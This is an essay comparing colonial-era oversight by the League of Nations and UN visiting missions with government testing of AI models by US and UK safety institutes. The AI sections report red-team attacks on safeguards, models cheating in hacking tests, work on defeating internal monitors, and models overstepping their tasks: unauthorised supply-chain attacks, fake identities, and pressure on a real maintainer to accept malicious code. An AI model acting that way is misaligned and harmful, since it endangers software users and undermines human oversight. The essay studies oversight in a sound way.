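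A lawsuit is the only one of these routes that normally forces a developer to answer an outsider's complaint on the record. It can achieve far more than a League petition could, because a court can demand internal documents and award damages. But it requires a lawyer and usually an injury, and a settlement can end it before the facts become public. A petitioner in Togo, by contrast, needed only someone who could write, and the government had to comment even on most petitions that the Commission later rejected.

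An institute with no power to punish could copy that part of the League's procedure by sending serious complaints to developers and publishing their replies. It would have to withhold the names of staff who complain, which the League never managed to do for petitioners. A developer could refuse to comment, as Britain and France did over petitions from the Cameroonian nationalists, but the institute could publish the refusal.

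## Inspection visits to the trust territories

The Mandates Commission could rarely check a petition because its members could not visit the territories. The Covenant gave them no right to inspect, and the governments that had blocked hearings for petitioners in Geneva were unlikely to let inspectors collect complaints there. The response to the planter Fortie's request for an impartial observer in Tanganyika suggests that the members did not always want help from observers either.

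The League of Nations could not send inspectors to its mandates, but the UN Charter of 1945 allowed visits to the trust territories. Under Article 87, the governing country had to agree to the dates of each visit, so it always knew when the inspectors were coming.

### How a visiting mission worked

The trust territories lay in three regions, East Africa, West Africa and the Pacific, and the Council normally sent a mission to one region each year. For each mission it chose four of its member states, two that governed trust territories and two that did not. Each state nominated one person, usually one of its delegates in New York. According to the United Nations digest, the 1957 mission to East Africa lasted 102 days, 40 of them in Tanganyika. The 1956 mission to the Pacific spent 13 days in Western Samoa.

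Members of the UN Trusteeship Council scheduled visits around the governing powers' preferences. In February 1951 Belgium suggested July to September for its territory of Ruanda-Urundi and for Tanganyika, while Britain preferred mid-September for Tanganyika. They settled the dates in a few minutes and left October for Somaliland if Italy agreed (*Official Records*, 1951).

When the General Assembly asked for a special mission on the future of the two Togolands, France objected that the wording of Article 87 of the Charter allowed only regular periodic visits. The Council gave the job to the regular mission of 1955 instead. The Council could also hold special investigations if the governing power agreed, but it set up none under that rule between 1955 and 1959.

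After its tour, a mission wrote a report on each territory. The governing power and the other Council members received it first, and the public received it two to four weeks later. The Council debated the report alongside the governing power's written reply, then invited that government to consider the conclusions carefully. It printed the report and the reply together. A government could therefore dispute the findings but not keep them from the public.

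### Crowded programmes and the choice of members

Local officials usually drew up the itinerary. The mission that toured West Africa in 1952 found this such a hindrance that its members wrote a separate paper about it, the UN Trusteeship Council's *Report on Procedures of Visiting Missions* (1953). On a typical day they left one town early in the morning and reached the next around noon. After greetings from officials and chiefs, they had the afternoon to see the area, collect petitions and hear people speak. They finished after dark, few places had electric light, and their hosts then expected them at a reception or dinner.

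The mission's members received 4,235 written communications, sometimes more than 300 in a day. Most were about the division of the Ewe people between British and French rule. The members did not find time to meet about the Togoland letters until the mission had left Togoland and reached Ngaoundéré, in Cameroon. They could look into complaints on the spot only where someone had also spoken to them in person. They eventually forwarded 120 communications to New York as formal petitions.

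The members put their crowded programme down to a natural wish to show them everything, and accused no one of hiding things. They praised the liaison officers who got them out of some engagements. But a full programme, whatever its motive, keeps inspectors from following up complaints. The mission asked to see each proposed programme a few days ahead and to have regular free periods for reading and investigation. The General Assembly had already recommended sending missions to fewer territories at a time. Francis Sayre, the American delegate, pointed out in 1951 that this would mean more missions and higher costs.

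In July 1949 Britain nominated Sir Alan Burns for a mission to the Pacific. The Soviet delegate, Soldatov, objected that only states without trust territories should take part, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1949). The Council approved Burns by nine votes to one. Soldatov raised the same objection to New Zealand and the United States in 1951 and lost by eleven votes to one.

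He had a point, since a state that expected inspectors of its own had a reason to be lenient with others. But someone who had run a colony might know better what to ask, and governments would find that person's criticism harder to dismiss. The 1954 mission to Tanganyika gave some evidence, because its members from governing powers disagreed with each other.

### Western Samoa in 1947

The first petition that led to a UN mission came from Western Samoa, whose petitioners the Mandates Commission had condemned in 1928. On 28 October 1946 New Zealand sent the UN a draft agreement to make Western Samoa a trust territory, and two days later it showed the draft to Samoan leaders. One of them complained that Samoans should have been shown a document about their future earlier.

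At the leaders' request, the administrator called a fono, or assembly, of all Samoa, which opened on 13 November. He handed out 180 copies of the draft in Samoan, and officials then stayed away while the Samoans discussed it for four days. On 18 November the leaders gave him a petition for self-government, with New Zealand as "Protector and Adviser", the role Britain had in the neighbouring kingdom of Tonga. They also raised the division of the islands between New Zealand and the United States. The signatories included the three Fautua, who were the territory's highest chiefs and official advisers, and all four Samoan members of the Legislative Council. New Zealand's representatives argued for two more days that the draft was compatible with these aims, but the Samoans would not accept it. The General Assembly still approved the agreement in December.

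New Zealand, the governing power, forwarded the petition in January 1947. In April its delegate, Sir Carl Berendsen, asked the Trusteeship Council to investigate on the spot, and the Council agreed unanimously. Very few governing powers requested inspections of the territories they governed.

The United Nations (1947) report on the mission describes what followed. Sayre, then the Council's president, led the mission. The other members were Pierre Ryckmans, a former governor-general of the Belgian Congo, and Eduardo Cruz-Coke, a Chilean senator. The anthropologist Felix Keesing advised them. They met Fraser in Wellington and reached Samoa on 4 July with a representative of the prime minister and the senior official for the island territories, who stayed for most of the visit.

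For the first two weeks the mission met officials, Samoan leaders, European residents and missionaries in Apia, the capital. It spent three days in Tonga to see how the arrangement in the petition worked. Then it travelled around Samoa's two main islands by car, boat and canoe and on foot, holding public meetings in the larger villages. It spent the last three weeks holding further meetings and drafting its report, and left on 28 August.

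The mission held many of its interviews in private. Nearly every public speaker said that Samoans were united behind the petition, but some Samoans told the mission privately that many people, perhaps most, wanted self-government, though not immediately. Several of these witnesses had ties to the administration, so the members gave their statements less weight. But the mission also learned that Samoan custom required people to accept a collective decision in public even if they disagreed. The district of Falealili, which had signed the petition, now openly asked for a period of preparation before self-government. The members could not agree on how many Samoans had doubts, but they all thought the opposition, which concerned only the timing, was "politically negligible".

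The mission also asked the Samoan leaders to say exactly what they meant by self-government. They produced a plan in late July. On 27 August, while the mission was still in Apia, New Zealand's acting prime minister, Walter Nash, announced the government's own plan in parliament.

| Subject | Samoan leaders' plan, July 1947 | New Zealand's plan, August 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the government | The three Fautua | The administrator, advised by a council that includes the Fautua |
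| Legislature | 41 Samoans and three or four Europeans | 14 Samoans, five Europeans and six officials |
| New Zealand's veto | Limited, with an appeal to the UN | A general power to disallow laws; consent needed on defence, immigration and some other subjects |
| Public service | A local board to choose staff on merit | An independent authority in Samoa |
| Former German estates | Return to the Samoan government | New Zealand keeps them but spends the profits on Samoa |

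In November 1947, New Zealand's parliament passed a law that gave Samoans their first majority in the territory's legislature, which New Zealand could still overrule. The law took effect the following March. It gave the petitioners less than they wanted, but it did give them a real share in ruling the territory.

### Whether the visit caused the reforms

The mission's own report contains evidence against crediting it with the policy, although the timing makes it look responsible. New Zealand was considering plans to carry out the trusteeship agreement before the mission arrived. Nash traced the policy back further, to steps before the war and a visit by Fraser in 1944. The mission's members were pleased that the government's plans were so close to their own recommendations, which they did not complete until 12 September. The similarity proves little, because New Zealand had kept the mission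 informed of its plans and the mission had told both sides how its thinking was developing, so each could have influenced the other.

Samoan leaders had good reason not to accept an offer from New Zealand while their petition was pending, since the UN might later recommend something better. The mission's members worked out that a formal answer from the General Assembly could not arrive before New Zealand's 1948 parliamentary session ended. The mission informally told both sides what it was likely to recommend, which allowed them to negotiate straight away.

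The visit also increased the pressure for change. When the leaders drafted the petition, they called self-government their "ultimate aim". The demand for immediate self-government grew only after they heard that a mission was coming. An observer with links to the New Zealand government told the mission's members that the petition and the mission had given the movement such momentum that "even the leaders could not stop it now".

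The mission therefore probably brought the reforms forward and may have made them more generous, but there is not enough evidence to credit it with the decision to reform. A draft of the government's plans from June 1947 would show how much they changed during the visit.

### Samoa with and without a visit

Samoans petitioned for self-government under the same governing power in 1928 and in 1946. The first time nobody visited, and the Mandates Commission backed New Zealand. After the second petition, inspectors came and Samoans gained a majority in the legislature. This looks like a good test of inspection, but much else had changed in between:

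- The Labour Party, which had made peace with the Mau, had governed New Zealand since 1935.
- The mandate did not mention self-government, whereas the UN Charter and the new trusteeship agreement both made it an aim.
- The petitioners of 1946 were leaders whom New Zealand itself recognised, meeting at an assembly that its administrator had called. In 1928 the government regarded the Mau's leaders as agitators.
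- The Mau's boycott had almost paralysed the administration for years, so officials knew what another refusal could cost.
- High prices for Samoan exports had given the territory the greatest boom in its history, which made it easier to pay for roads, schools and training.

The change of government matters most because it probably explains both the visit and the reforms. The ministers who deported Olaf Nelson would not have invited inspectors to ask Samoans about the deportation. So the comparison cannot show that a visit in 1928 would have produced the same result.

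The 1947 visit to Western Samoa is better evidence of what inspectors can learn. In 1928 the Commission had only documents and New Zealand's witnesses, but the 1947 visitors could ask villagers directly. In every district except Falealili, they were met by people wearing the old Mau uniform, a blue waistcloth with a white stripe. After eight weeks, the visitors concluded that the wish for self-government was genuine and went back decades. A visit in 1928 would have made the Commission's verdict much harder to defend, even if New Zealand had ignored the inspectors.

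New Zealand continued to use inspection this way. In 1958 it asked for a separate mission to Western Samoa to assess how ready the territory was for the end of trusteeship, and the Council sent one the next year. Samoa became independent in January 1962.

### A timetable for Tanganyika

Britain was a much less willing host in Tanganyika. The General Assembly had invited governing powers to estimate how long each territory would need to reach self-government, but Britain had not done so. The mission that visited in 1954 estimated 20 to 25 years. At the time, Africans, Europeans and Asians had equal numbers of unofficial seats in the legislature, although Africans were about 99 per cent of the population. The mission suggested that after three years Africans should have more of these seats than either of the other groups.

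Three of the four members, Rikhi Jaipal of India, Eguizabal of El Salvador and Mason Sears of the United States, supported the main recommendations. The chairman, Reid of New Zealand, dissented. Reid and Sears both came from governing powers, so that alone did not determine how a member voted. Sears was not following instructions. According to a State Department note, he told the Council in February 1955 that his views differed somewhat from those of his government, which opposed a timetable.

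The colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told the House of Commons in March that a timetable was "wholly unacceptable". He quoted the government's written reply, in which it criticised an "accumulated substructure of error" in the mission's report. The UN could inquire, he said, but Britain alone would decide which recommendations to carry out. He also complained that the mission had paid too much attention to the Tanganyika African National Union, a new nationalist party, and too little to chiefs and elected councils (Hansard, 1955). He accepted the proposals on training Africans for the civil service, which he said broadly matched what Britain already intended.

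Jaipal answered the criticism at the Council by saying that any minor errors had come from what officials and others told the mission, and had not affected its main recommendations. The mission had raised the timetable with the governor, who said it would be better to discuss it in London. There, the colonial secretary told the member from El Salvador that Britain opposed the whole principle, and left no room for discussion. Jaipal also pointed out that Britain had voted for a much shorter deadline for Italian-ruled Somaliland. France took Britain's side. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records* (1955) show that the French delegate thought self-government might be 25 years away even on an optimistic view, but that fixing a date so early would be dangerous.

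The Council did not endorse the timetable that year, but in April 1956 it voted eight to five to ask Britain for intermediate targets and dates (Hansard, 1956). British ministers were much happier with the next mission's report, which Lennox-Boyd called "helpful and constructive" in February 1958 (Hansard, 1958). A conference in Dar es Salaam settled the remaining steps to independence in March 1961 (Colonial Office, *Tanganyika Constitutional Conference*, 1961), and Tanganyika became independent that December.

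The estimate that had annoyed London was therefore too cautious by at least thirteen years. The growth of the nationalist party and Britain's withdrawal from other African colonies are more obvious causes of the earlier independence than the mission, whose timetable Britain rejected. But the mission did make Britain explain publicly why it would not name a date, and it gave a young party international attention, as Lennox-Boyd complained. To show that it also brought independence forward, a historian would need Colonial Office papers in which officials moved faster because of the UN.

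### French Cameroon in 1955

The mission to French Cameroon in late 1955 changed little, although it stayed for 32 days. Early that year the Council had refused to hear three petitioners from the territory and suggested they take their grievances to the next visiting mission. By the time the mission arrived, France had banned the UPC. The inspectors refused to accept letters sent through banned groups, so they had much less evidence from the opposition when an independent account of the spring's riots and the ban would have been most useful.

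Unlike New Zealand in Samoa, France had not asked for an inquiry. The members also would not accept letters from organisations that France had banned. In early 1956 three of these organisations asked to speak to the Council in New York, and the Council refused by seven votes to five because France had dissolved them. France kept the ban, and the UPC was still illegal when Cameroon became independent in January 1960.

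## Government testing of AI models with the developer's consent

An AI safety institute, like a UN visiting mission, needs the consent of the party it inspects. Once institute staff have access, they can look much more closely than a mission could, because they can run the same model many times and read a record of each attempt.

### Agreements and access

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Britain's AI Security Institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its index of announcements, *Updates on AISI's work*, also lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Meta is the most prominent American developer missing from both institutes' announcements, and xAI is missing from the British ones. In December 2026 Meta was among six companies that promised the White House they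 would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. But the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The institutes do not need permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download, but they have to wait for its release unless the developer cooperates. In 2026 the British institute found that two of these open-weight models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier.

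NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes American agreements that cover tests before and after release and allow some of the work to take place in classified settings. Developers often supply a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can learn what it could do if its protections failed. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement sets no minimum time for a test.

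Both institutes measure models' dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with chemical and biological weapons. They also attack the safeguards to see how hard it is to make a model do something its developer has forbidden. The British institute has more recently studied how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them, for instance whether they would sabotage AI safety research.

### The weaknesses reported in 2025

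The companies have published the most detailed accounts of the institutes' findings. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the two institutes had found in the companies' systems.

CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), under some conditions a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI had received early access to the product, but it seems to have found the flaws later, after customers were already using the released version.

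The British institute tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after each round before the testers tried again. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing product settings, fixing how it enforced its rules and retraining some classifiers, but it did not say how many reports led to a fix or how long each fix took. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were much stronger. Its testers could still find general ways around them, but only with sophisticated methods that set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

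Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the classifiers that protected its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these one at a time, but another was so general that the company redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of problem. Anthropic gave no dates, so it is unclear how long any of the weaknesses stayed open.

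Both companies had an interest in advertising a successful partnership with governments, but they also admitted specific failures, and the institutes endorsed their accounts. In the terms used for the colonial record, most of these changes were remedies in single cases, but Anthropic's redesign went further. The changes probably count as constraint, because the developers' own checks had missed the flaws. Someone else might have found the flaws eventually, since OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards alone.

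The institutes gave the companies information they were glad to have. OpenAI needed no persuading to fix ChatGPT Agent, because no developer wants a stranger to take over its customers' accounts. Neither company described disputing a finding or resisting a change. The 2025 cases are therefore good evidence that government testers can help a willing developer, but they provide almost no evidence about whether testers can influence one that does not want to change.

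### The December 2026 cyber study

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into by itself. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weak route, so the models had to find their own way through.

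The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off and without internet access. The figures below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

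The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute also made a setup error, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. The models had no login details, but they started like an attacker who already has a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can move through a well-defended network than that they can get into one from outside. The next version of the range will test these two abilities separately. No security team was defending the network, so the study does not show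 whether one would have caught the models.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its top rating for cyber risk, "Critical", when it released the model in November. One criterion for that rating is the ability to plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The institute concluded that its results supported the rating for both Astra models. The setup error weakens that support somewhat, because the models did not have to begin from outside. Even so, the study gave the public a reason other than OpenAI's word to believe the rating. Publishing a finding that a developer had rated a model too low would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

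OpenAI told The Guardian that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cyber requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. Thesis9 relays this statement, which gives the order of events but does not credit the institute for the safeguards. The company's own "Critical" rating gave it enough reason to add them.

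### Whether a finding has delayed a release

Tests by AI safety institutes in 2025 led to stronger safeguards on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. But the developers did not say they had delayed or cancelled a model because of what an institute found.

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the clearest case of government testing changing a developer's behaviour. On 28 September 2026, the day the cancellation became public, the British institute published a worrying result on the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In 29.2 per cent of simulations, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It invented identities and submitted harmful code to simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Nobody had authorised these attacks, and the model attempted them more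 often than earlier OpenAI models did.

OpenAI gave a similar fault, going beyond the assigned task, as one reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have seen the British institute's results before they were published, but it attributed the decision to its own standards and tests, and no public evidence connects the decision to the institute's work. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for more than three weeks when the institute published its results.

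The US government did force a withdrawal that summer. It banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos models after the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, raised concerns that users could bypass the safeguards. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, does not say whether CAISI's testers had raised the problem. Even if they had, the ban relied on a legal power that CAISI does not have.

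### How Britain lost access to Anthropic's models

In July 2026 one of the British institute's own tests caused a security incident. The institute had given AI agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and some of the agents then acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and nobody was harmed. The institute published an incident report and tightened its security. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) examines why the model behaved as it did.

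Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. Anthropic accepted that both the model's behaviour and failures in security controls had contributed. It paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its containment and monitoring. In Anthropic's own simulations, the next version, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The incident may have encouraged that improvement, but Mythos 5.1 was released only a few weeks after it.

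Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 in early September without letting the British institute test it, the first time it had done so. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations for the time being. This explanation is incomplete because, as Ticong points out, the institute had been able to test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations.

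There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute for an embarrassing report, although the timing invites the suspicion. Pressure from Washington is more likely. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that later that month, after the White House had asked both companies to hold back newer models, an American official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". This explanation does not quite fit, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

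Staff at the institute and officials in London were worried about losing access to Mythos 5.1, but neither side explained the decision in public. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued "to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and others. An overseer that depends on goodwill has reason to be polite about losing access. The governing powers, by contrast, had accepted periodic visits in principle.

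### Limits of time, money and timing

The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November. Four days was enough because the model usually needed about 15 hours. But GPT-6 Astra had a median time of 42.6 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded mostly failures. The institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time. A short test can therefore make a dangerous model look safe. It can also leave the developer little time to act on the results, because a company can change a filter in a few days but can rarely retrain a model that fast.

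The results also take skill to interpret. In July 2026 the British institute reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking tests. Testers who looked only at the scores could easily misjudge a model that had cheated, so someone has to read the records of what it did.

CAISI is poorly equipped for such work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has had to run both NIST and the center. Even the more stable British institute has to keep up with several developers that release new models every few months.

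Testing shortly before release also comes too late to catch some risks, because developers use new models internally before they sell them. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did so during OpenAI's own testing. The British institute has begun to work on this problem. In July 2026 it described its attempts to defeat the systems that developers use to monitor AI inside their companies. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic are probably better placed to see how a company uses its models day to day.

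### The case for keeping it voluntary

The best argument for testing with consent is the quality of the access that developers gave in 2025. OpenAI gave the British testers unfinished safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, internal guidance on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. It also built special configurations for them during the work. Anthropic shared design documents and descriptions of known weaknesses, let testers see live scores from its classifiers, and communicated with them daily at critical times. Anthropic argues that testers with this much access can find complex flaws that a single evaluation would miss.

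A law could hardly list all of this in advance. If the testers could also impose fines, a developer's lawyers would want to check every document before the company shared it, and engineers would be more careful about what they admitted. OpenAI might still have repaired ChatGPT Agent within a day, but it might not have invited CAISI to look for flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute describes its work in similar terms. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists two purposes, informing governments about risks and helping developers make their systems more secure, and credits the results to the companies' in-depth access.

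This is a good argument against giving the testers enforcement powers, but a much weaker one against making access compulsory. A law could require developers to give testers access to each new model for a minimum period, attach no penalty to what the testers find, and leave deeper cooperation voluntary. Such a law would have given Britain the right to test Mythos 5.1, although it might not have been much use if the US government had told Anthropic to refuse. Developers do not seem hostile to the testing itself, since by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

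### Who publishes the findings

The UN published each visiting mission's report together with the governing power's reply, but the institutes have no such rule. When announcing their agreements and joint work, neither the institutes nor the developers have explained who makes the final decision on publication.

In practice, how much the institutes publish has varied. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly published their evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, each after the model's release. In 2025 they left it to the companies to describe the flaws. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentions "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' websites for details. By 2026 the British institute was itself publishing unflattering results on named models, as well as an account of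 its own security failure. The American institute, CAISI, had stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August Congress began to ask why.

There are good reasons to keep some findings secret. Attackers could use a full account of a weakness until the developer fixes it, and an unreleased model is a trade secret. But these reasons do not apply to disclosing that a test took place, or to describing the result in general terms once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI received more than a dozen reports from the British institute and said that "some" led to each kind of fix. A UN-style report would have included the number of problems the testers still considered open, alongside OpenAI's response.

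## Publicity, revolt and rival states in the 1920s

Publicity was the only pressure the Mandates Commission could apply. Few people read about land tenure or liquor duties, but revolts drew worldwide attention. Two of them, in South West Africa and Syria, tested how far publicity could influence a government that had bombed or shelled people under its mandate.

### How a local event reached Geneva

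The press usually reported the news first, and campaigners such as the Anti-Slavery Society in London took it up. Petitions followed. The Nation's *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, a review of Pedersen's *The Guardians*, reports that 84 per cent of them came from the Middle Eastern mandates and that the Commission upheld about a tenth of all petitions. The League's secretariat also sent the Commission's members monthly bundles of decrees, official papers and extracts from parliamentary debates. Members could therefore read an opposition politician's speech from Cape Town before they questioned South Africa.

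The Commission then examined the government's representative, if necessary at a special session, and the League printed the minutes. The League Assembly, where every member state had a seat, debated the Commission's work each year in front of reporters. At first, few countries that did not govern mandates took part. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923) record a complaint by the Commission's president, Theodoli, that governing powers had made six of the ten detailed speeches on mandates in 1922. Delegates from Sweden, Norway, Haiti and India made the others.

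### The attack on the Bondelswarts

The Bondelswarts were a small, very poor community in the dry south of South West Africa. In 1889 a land company obtained a concession over about 67,000 square kilometres of their territory, and by 1922 their reserve covered less than 1,900. In *High Treason*, Gordon (2022) used court and government archives to reconstruct what happened to them under South African rule.

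One of the Bondelswarts' main grievances was a tax on dogs. In 1921 the administration raised it from 5 to 20 shillings for the first dog, when a worker earned 10 to 15 shillings a month. Their leader, Jacobus Christian, had people bring their dogs to one place to see whether they could manage without the dogs. Jackals killed many of the remaining sheep and goats within about a week, according to a missionary who knew the reserve well.

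In April 1922 Abraham Morris, who had led guerrillas against the Germans, returned to the territory without permission. The Bondelswarts stopped the police from arresting him. The administrator, Gysbert Hofmeyr, made himself commander-in-chief and sent about 400 men with machine guns, cannon and aeroplanes. They killed more than 115 men, women and children and lost two men. Morris died on 3 June, and the survivors surrendered a few days later.

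At the League Assembly that September, South Africa's delegate, Sir Edgar Walton, handed over Hofmeyr's report on the fighting and promised a full and impartial inquiry. The Assembly welcomed the promise and asked the Commission to take up the case. It also asked South Africa to help the victims and restore their remaining livestock.

Gordon says Jan Smuts, South Africa's prime minister and one of the League's founders, set up the inquiry under national and international pressure. Two of its three members found many Bondelswarts living on the "extreme edge of destitution" and criticised the administration. The third defended Hofmeyr. According to the Waikato Times' *African Native Revolt* (1923), the report also held that officials should have warned the Bondelswarts and called on them to surrender before bombing them.

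South Africa's Labour Party attacked the government over the report in May 1923. Smuts told parliament that the debate pained him because foreigners who did not know the local situation would read it. He was evidently worried about the country's reputation abroad, although he was also answering critics at home.

### The Commission's quarrel and its findings

Smuts sent Major Herbst, the territory's secretary, to Geneva to explain the affair. Herbst had been deeply involved in putting down the Bondelswarts. He disparaged the South African inquiry, which his own government had forwarded without saying whether it agreed with its conclusions. All the Commission's documents came from South Africa, and they contradicted each other.

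The minutes show that the members disagreed about how far they could judge on such evidence. Theodoli, an Italian, wrote that the administration had used force rather than persuasion and had acted for the settlers. He argued that in a mandate the Africans' interests came first and the whites' second. Pierre Orts of Belgium replied that neither the Covenant nor the mandate set out this order, and that South Africa could fairly ask where the Commission had found it. Lord Lugard objected to any suggestion that colonial powers in general neglected their African subjects. He wanted to leave out detailed criticism where local accounts conflicted.

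Freire d'Andrade of Portugal went furthest in South Africa's favour. He thought the Bondelswarts had reasons for discontent but not for rebellion, and that excessive severity was "not proved". Theodoli handed over the chair before the report was finished, citing fatigue, but he also told his colleagues that he disagreed with them on substance, not just wording. The Commission attached his statement to its report.

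The majority's verdict was still harsh. It named three immediate causes:

- the dog tax, which had led to about 140 prosecutions
- a vagrancy law that allowed the police to arrest any African who had no visible lawful means of support, which the law set at ten cattle or fifty sheep or goats
- a law under which whites kept their own branding irons but Africans had to rely on the administration's

The majority saw distrust between the races behind these. It found that Hofmeyr had exaggerated the danger, that he could have prevented the rebellion by stepping in earlier, and that he had put it down too harshly. It also criticised him for leading the troops himself, since this left the Bondelswarts with no higher official to appeal to and nobody impartial to judge how the troops behaved.

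Herbst read a draft and asked for a second hearing. He pleaded that severe criticism would damage Hofmeyr's standing with both whites and Africans and make the territory almost impossible to govern. He may have exaggerated, but his return to argue suggests he thought the report could do harm. Walton then published a reply saying the Commission had "failed altogether to realize the situation in South West Africa". In December 1923 the League Council took a gentler line, blaming the unsettled conditions left by German rule and the war and deploring a lack of comprehension "on both sides".

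The Commission missed its best source, the judgment in South Africa's trial of Christian for high treason. The judge gave his verdict in June 1923, weeks before Herbst spoke in Geneva. Unlike the official inquiry, the court heard sworn witnesses and let a defence lawyer question them. The judge found no proof of a conspiracy and condemned a police sergeant who had used coercion in building the case. He sentenced Christian to five years for bearing arms, which Christian had admitted. Gordon finds that the League's debates ignored the judgment, though it undermined much of Hofmeyr's story.

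### What changed for the Bondelswarts

Very little changed in practice. The administration had halved the dog tax in April 1922, before the fighting, so the League did not cause that cut. Smuts promoted Herbst to run native affairs for the whole of South Africa. A friend of Smuts who visited in 1925 wrote that he could hardly understand how anyone survived in such a barren place.

Christian's early release is the most likely candidate for a remedy. In 1924 Hofmeyr told the Commission that he had generously freed Christian and made him a salaried headman. In fact he had turned down an appeal for clemency from the Anti-Slavery Society that spring, and two weeks later Smuts ordered the release as part of a general amnesty for a planned royal visit. Gordon wonders whether the release was a symbolic admission of guilt. The amnesty is enough to explain it, but the release was convenient for South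 Africa, because active interest in the case at the League then died down.

The affair had more effect on the League than on South West Africa. Pedersen told Shenk that the outcry and hard work by League officials finally made the colonial powers agree to start reporting to Geneva. The timing fits this account, since the mandates system came fully into force only in the middle of 1922. The members also had to decide for the first time whether a mandate differed in principle from a well-run colony, and the quarrel between Theodoli and Lugard shows that they had not settled the question.

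### The shelling of Damascus

In the summer of 1925, a revolt broke out among the Druze, a religious community in southern Syria, and spread through much of Syria and Lebanon. The Mandates Commission had France's annual report to examine when it met that October. *The Syrian Revolt of 1925* (1977) says that the Commission refused the report, which covered only the fairly calm period before the revolt, and demanded a full account. The League of Nations' *Permanent Mandates Commission* (1925) gives a milder version, in which the Commission postponed its examination, told France that it was following events with "anxiety", and expected a special report in February. In both accounts, France could not settle the matter with a report that left out the revolt.

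Rebels entered Damascus on 18 October, and General Maurice Sarrail, the French high commissioner, had the city shelled without warning its civilians. The French fired on and off from six in the evening until noon the next day, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Images of the 1925 bombing of Damascus* (2019), but the 1977 article describes nearly 24 hours of continuous bombardment.

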